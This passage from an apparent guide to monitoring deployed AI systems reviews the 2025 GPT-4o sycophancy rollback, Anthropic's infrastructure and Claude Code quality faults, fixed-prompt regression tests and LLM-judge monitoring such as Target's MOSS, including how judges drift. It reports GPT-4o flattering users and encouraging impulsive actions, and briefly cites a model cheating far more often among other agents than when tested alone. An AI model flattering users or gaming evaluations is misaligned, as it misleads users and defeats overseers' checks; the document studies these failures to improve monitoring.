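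In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users given the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could have affected many people over that weekend.

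User feedback probably contributed to the problem too. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and believes that the combined changes in the update weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, a monitor tracking the share of thumbs-up ratings could have shown an improvement. The same problem limits what Levit and colleagues can learn about quality from ratings.

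A few months later, the fault lay in the software. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives an account of three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025:

- **Routing.** From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then made this more common, and at the worst hour on August 31 it affected 16% of requests.
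- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors.
- **Token selection.** A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

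None of these faults came from a change in what users asked. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change in traffic. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped identify the bugs.

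Even with perfect grading, the routing fault would have been hard to find in August because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose the model errs on 5% of correctly routed requests and 25% of misrouted ones. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the overall error rate is 8.2%, and by the formula used earlier for labels, the team would need about 340 graded answers for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If only 0.8% are misrouted, the error rate is 5.16%, and the team would need about 116,000. Individual users could notice sooner, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later messages were likely to go there too.

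A third case shows that it also matters where a team measures the input. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in early 2026 about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes. In March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep the model's text short. Internal use and evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, and Anthropic credits users' feedback with allowing it to find and fix them. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, the instruction lowered performance by 3% on one of them.

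Monitoring users' messages wouldn't have revealed any of these changes. But two of them altered the context that the model received. A team that recorded the full context could have noticed that some resumed sessions contained much less text than before, or that the system prompt had a new line. Anthropic already knew about the new line because it had written it, but it lacked evidence that the line made the answers worse.

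*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) also suggests that outside complaints often come before internal alarms. Bajaj classified 36 verifiable public incidents and rated 53% as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review. The incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers and companies' own accounts. Failures that an alarm caught early are less likely to appear in these sources, so the true share of silent failures may be lower.

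### Rerunning the same prompts

The most direct way to detect a change in the model is to give it the same prompts every day or every week and grade the answers. Since the prompts don't change, a change in the users can't explain a worse result. Input monitoring instead tracks changes in the inputs, on the assumption that the model stays the same.

Using the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a team runs 1,000 prompts and the share of acceptable answers falls from 80% to 77%. If the team had drawn a new random sample of prompts each time, this drop would be about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily explain. With the same prompts, the team can count the ones whose result changed. If 40 newly fail and 10 newly pass, the difference is

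(40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) = 4.2 standard errors

which is very unlikely to be chance. The advantage shrinks if the model's answers vary a lot from run to run. With 115 new failures and 85 new passes, the same three-point drop is only 2.1 standard errors. A team should therefore run the prompts several times on an unchanged model first, to learn how many results normally change.

Fixed prompts can detect only the failures somebody thought to test for. OpenAI had many evaluations, but none specifically tracked sycophancy, and it has since begun adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Accuracy scores can also miss a problem. In a study of AI agents cited by Bajaj, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

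The test prompts also have to reach the model the same way users' requests do. A test run on a correctly configured server will pass even if many users are being sent to a misconfigured one. Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems after the 2025 faults, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code after the 2026 faults.

A fixed test set also goes out of date as users change, as the old Excel tests did, and it may leave out context that affects the model's behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, testing agents alone would have shown a 7% cheating rate for a model that cheated 94% of the time among other agents. Vaid recommends evaluations in which agents can see other agents' graded work.

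### Grading live outputs when the judge can change

A team can grade a sample of the system's outputs for real users instead of relying on old prompts. This can detect worse behaviour caused by new requests, a change in context or a software fault. For agents, the sample should include the steps as well as the final answer because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. They also found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

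People are too slow and expensive to grade large samples, so companies use a language model as a judge. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system that has run for more than six months at Target, a large US retailer. It grades product recommendations, offers and search results instead of a chatbot's answers, but the method would be much the same. For recommendations, it works as follows every four hours:

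1. The software samples products, with more weight on those that get a lot of traffic, and retrieves the recommendations that appear with them.
2. OpenAI's o3 model reads the product titles and scores each recommendation from 1 to 10.
3. A score of 3 or less raises an alert, and a second prompt asks the model to classify the failure.
4. People review the alerts.

MOSS led to the discovery of two real defects. One was a statistical error that spoiled recommendations for some products viewed so rarely that the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in overall click rates. The other put unsuitable items into gaps in lists of products to buy together, such as an adult horror novel alongside a children's board book. The judge flagged 41.6% of the pairs in the old lists and 9.8% of those in lists from a newer set of algorithms.

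The judge makes many mistakes on individual cases. On recommendations that people had labelled, the version in use caught 58% of the bad ones, and only 53% of its alerts were correct. In a separate review that used a looser standard, experts considered 98 of 116 alerts from an earlier version worth acting on.

The judge is also a language model on somebody else's servers, so the company that runs it can change it without notice. Nesen and colleagues changed the response format and scoring instructions in the judges' prompt but kept the task descriptions. o3's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.83, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.67, and GPT-5's from 0.84 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. They changed the prompt rather than the model, but a silent model update could have effects of a similar size. The monitor would then report a change in the recommendations when only the judge had changed, or miss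 a real decline.

MOSS therefore also monitors its own scores. For each type of recommendation, it compares the latest run with the average of the past seven days. It warns if the mean score has fallen by 1.5 points or the share of flagged pairs has risen by 15 percentage points. To catch slow changes, it compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average, and warns if the score is 1 point lower or the flagged share is 10 percentage points higher.

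These thresholds are also fixed. Nesen and colleagues chose them by judgement and haven't yet measured the false alarm rate or how long a real change takes to trigger an alarm. The published accuracy figures suggest that the thresholds are high. The judge flags about 58% of bad recommendations and 12% of acceptable ones. If the share of bad recommendations doubled from 10% to 20%, the flagged share would rise from about 16% to 21%, well short of the 15-point threshold. The share of bad recommendations would have to rise by about 32 points to cross it.

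The check on the mean score can also miss slow declines. If the score falls steadily by 2 points a month, the seven-day and 30-day averages stay about 0.8 points apart, because the midpoints of the two periods are 11.5 days apart. The score could drop from 8 to 4 in two months without triggering that warning, although the flagged share might trigger a separate one.

A falling score also doesn't show whether the recommendations or the judge changed. Nesen and colleagues propose that a team regularly have the judge rescore a fixed set of old cases, called a calibration set. The cases stay the same, so if their scores change by more than the usual variation, the judge has changed. If people have also labelled the cases, the team can check whether the judge has become more or less accurate.

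A chatbot team could combine this with fixed prompts to narrow down the cause of a fall in its live scores:

| Scores on stored old answers | Scores on new answers to fixed prompts | Likely cause of the fall in live scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The requests or the context |
| Unchanged | Lower | The model or its software |
| Lower | Lower | The judge, possibly along with something else |

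The table can mislead if the fixed prompts miss the fault. If a team's fixed prompts all went to correctly configured servers, a routing error like Anthropic's would match the first row, and the team would look for a change in its users.

User reports can reveal failures that none of these tests cover, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are hard to turn into an alarm. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Users also can't report harm they don't notice, and some users of the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it.
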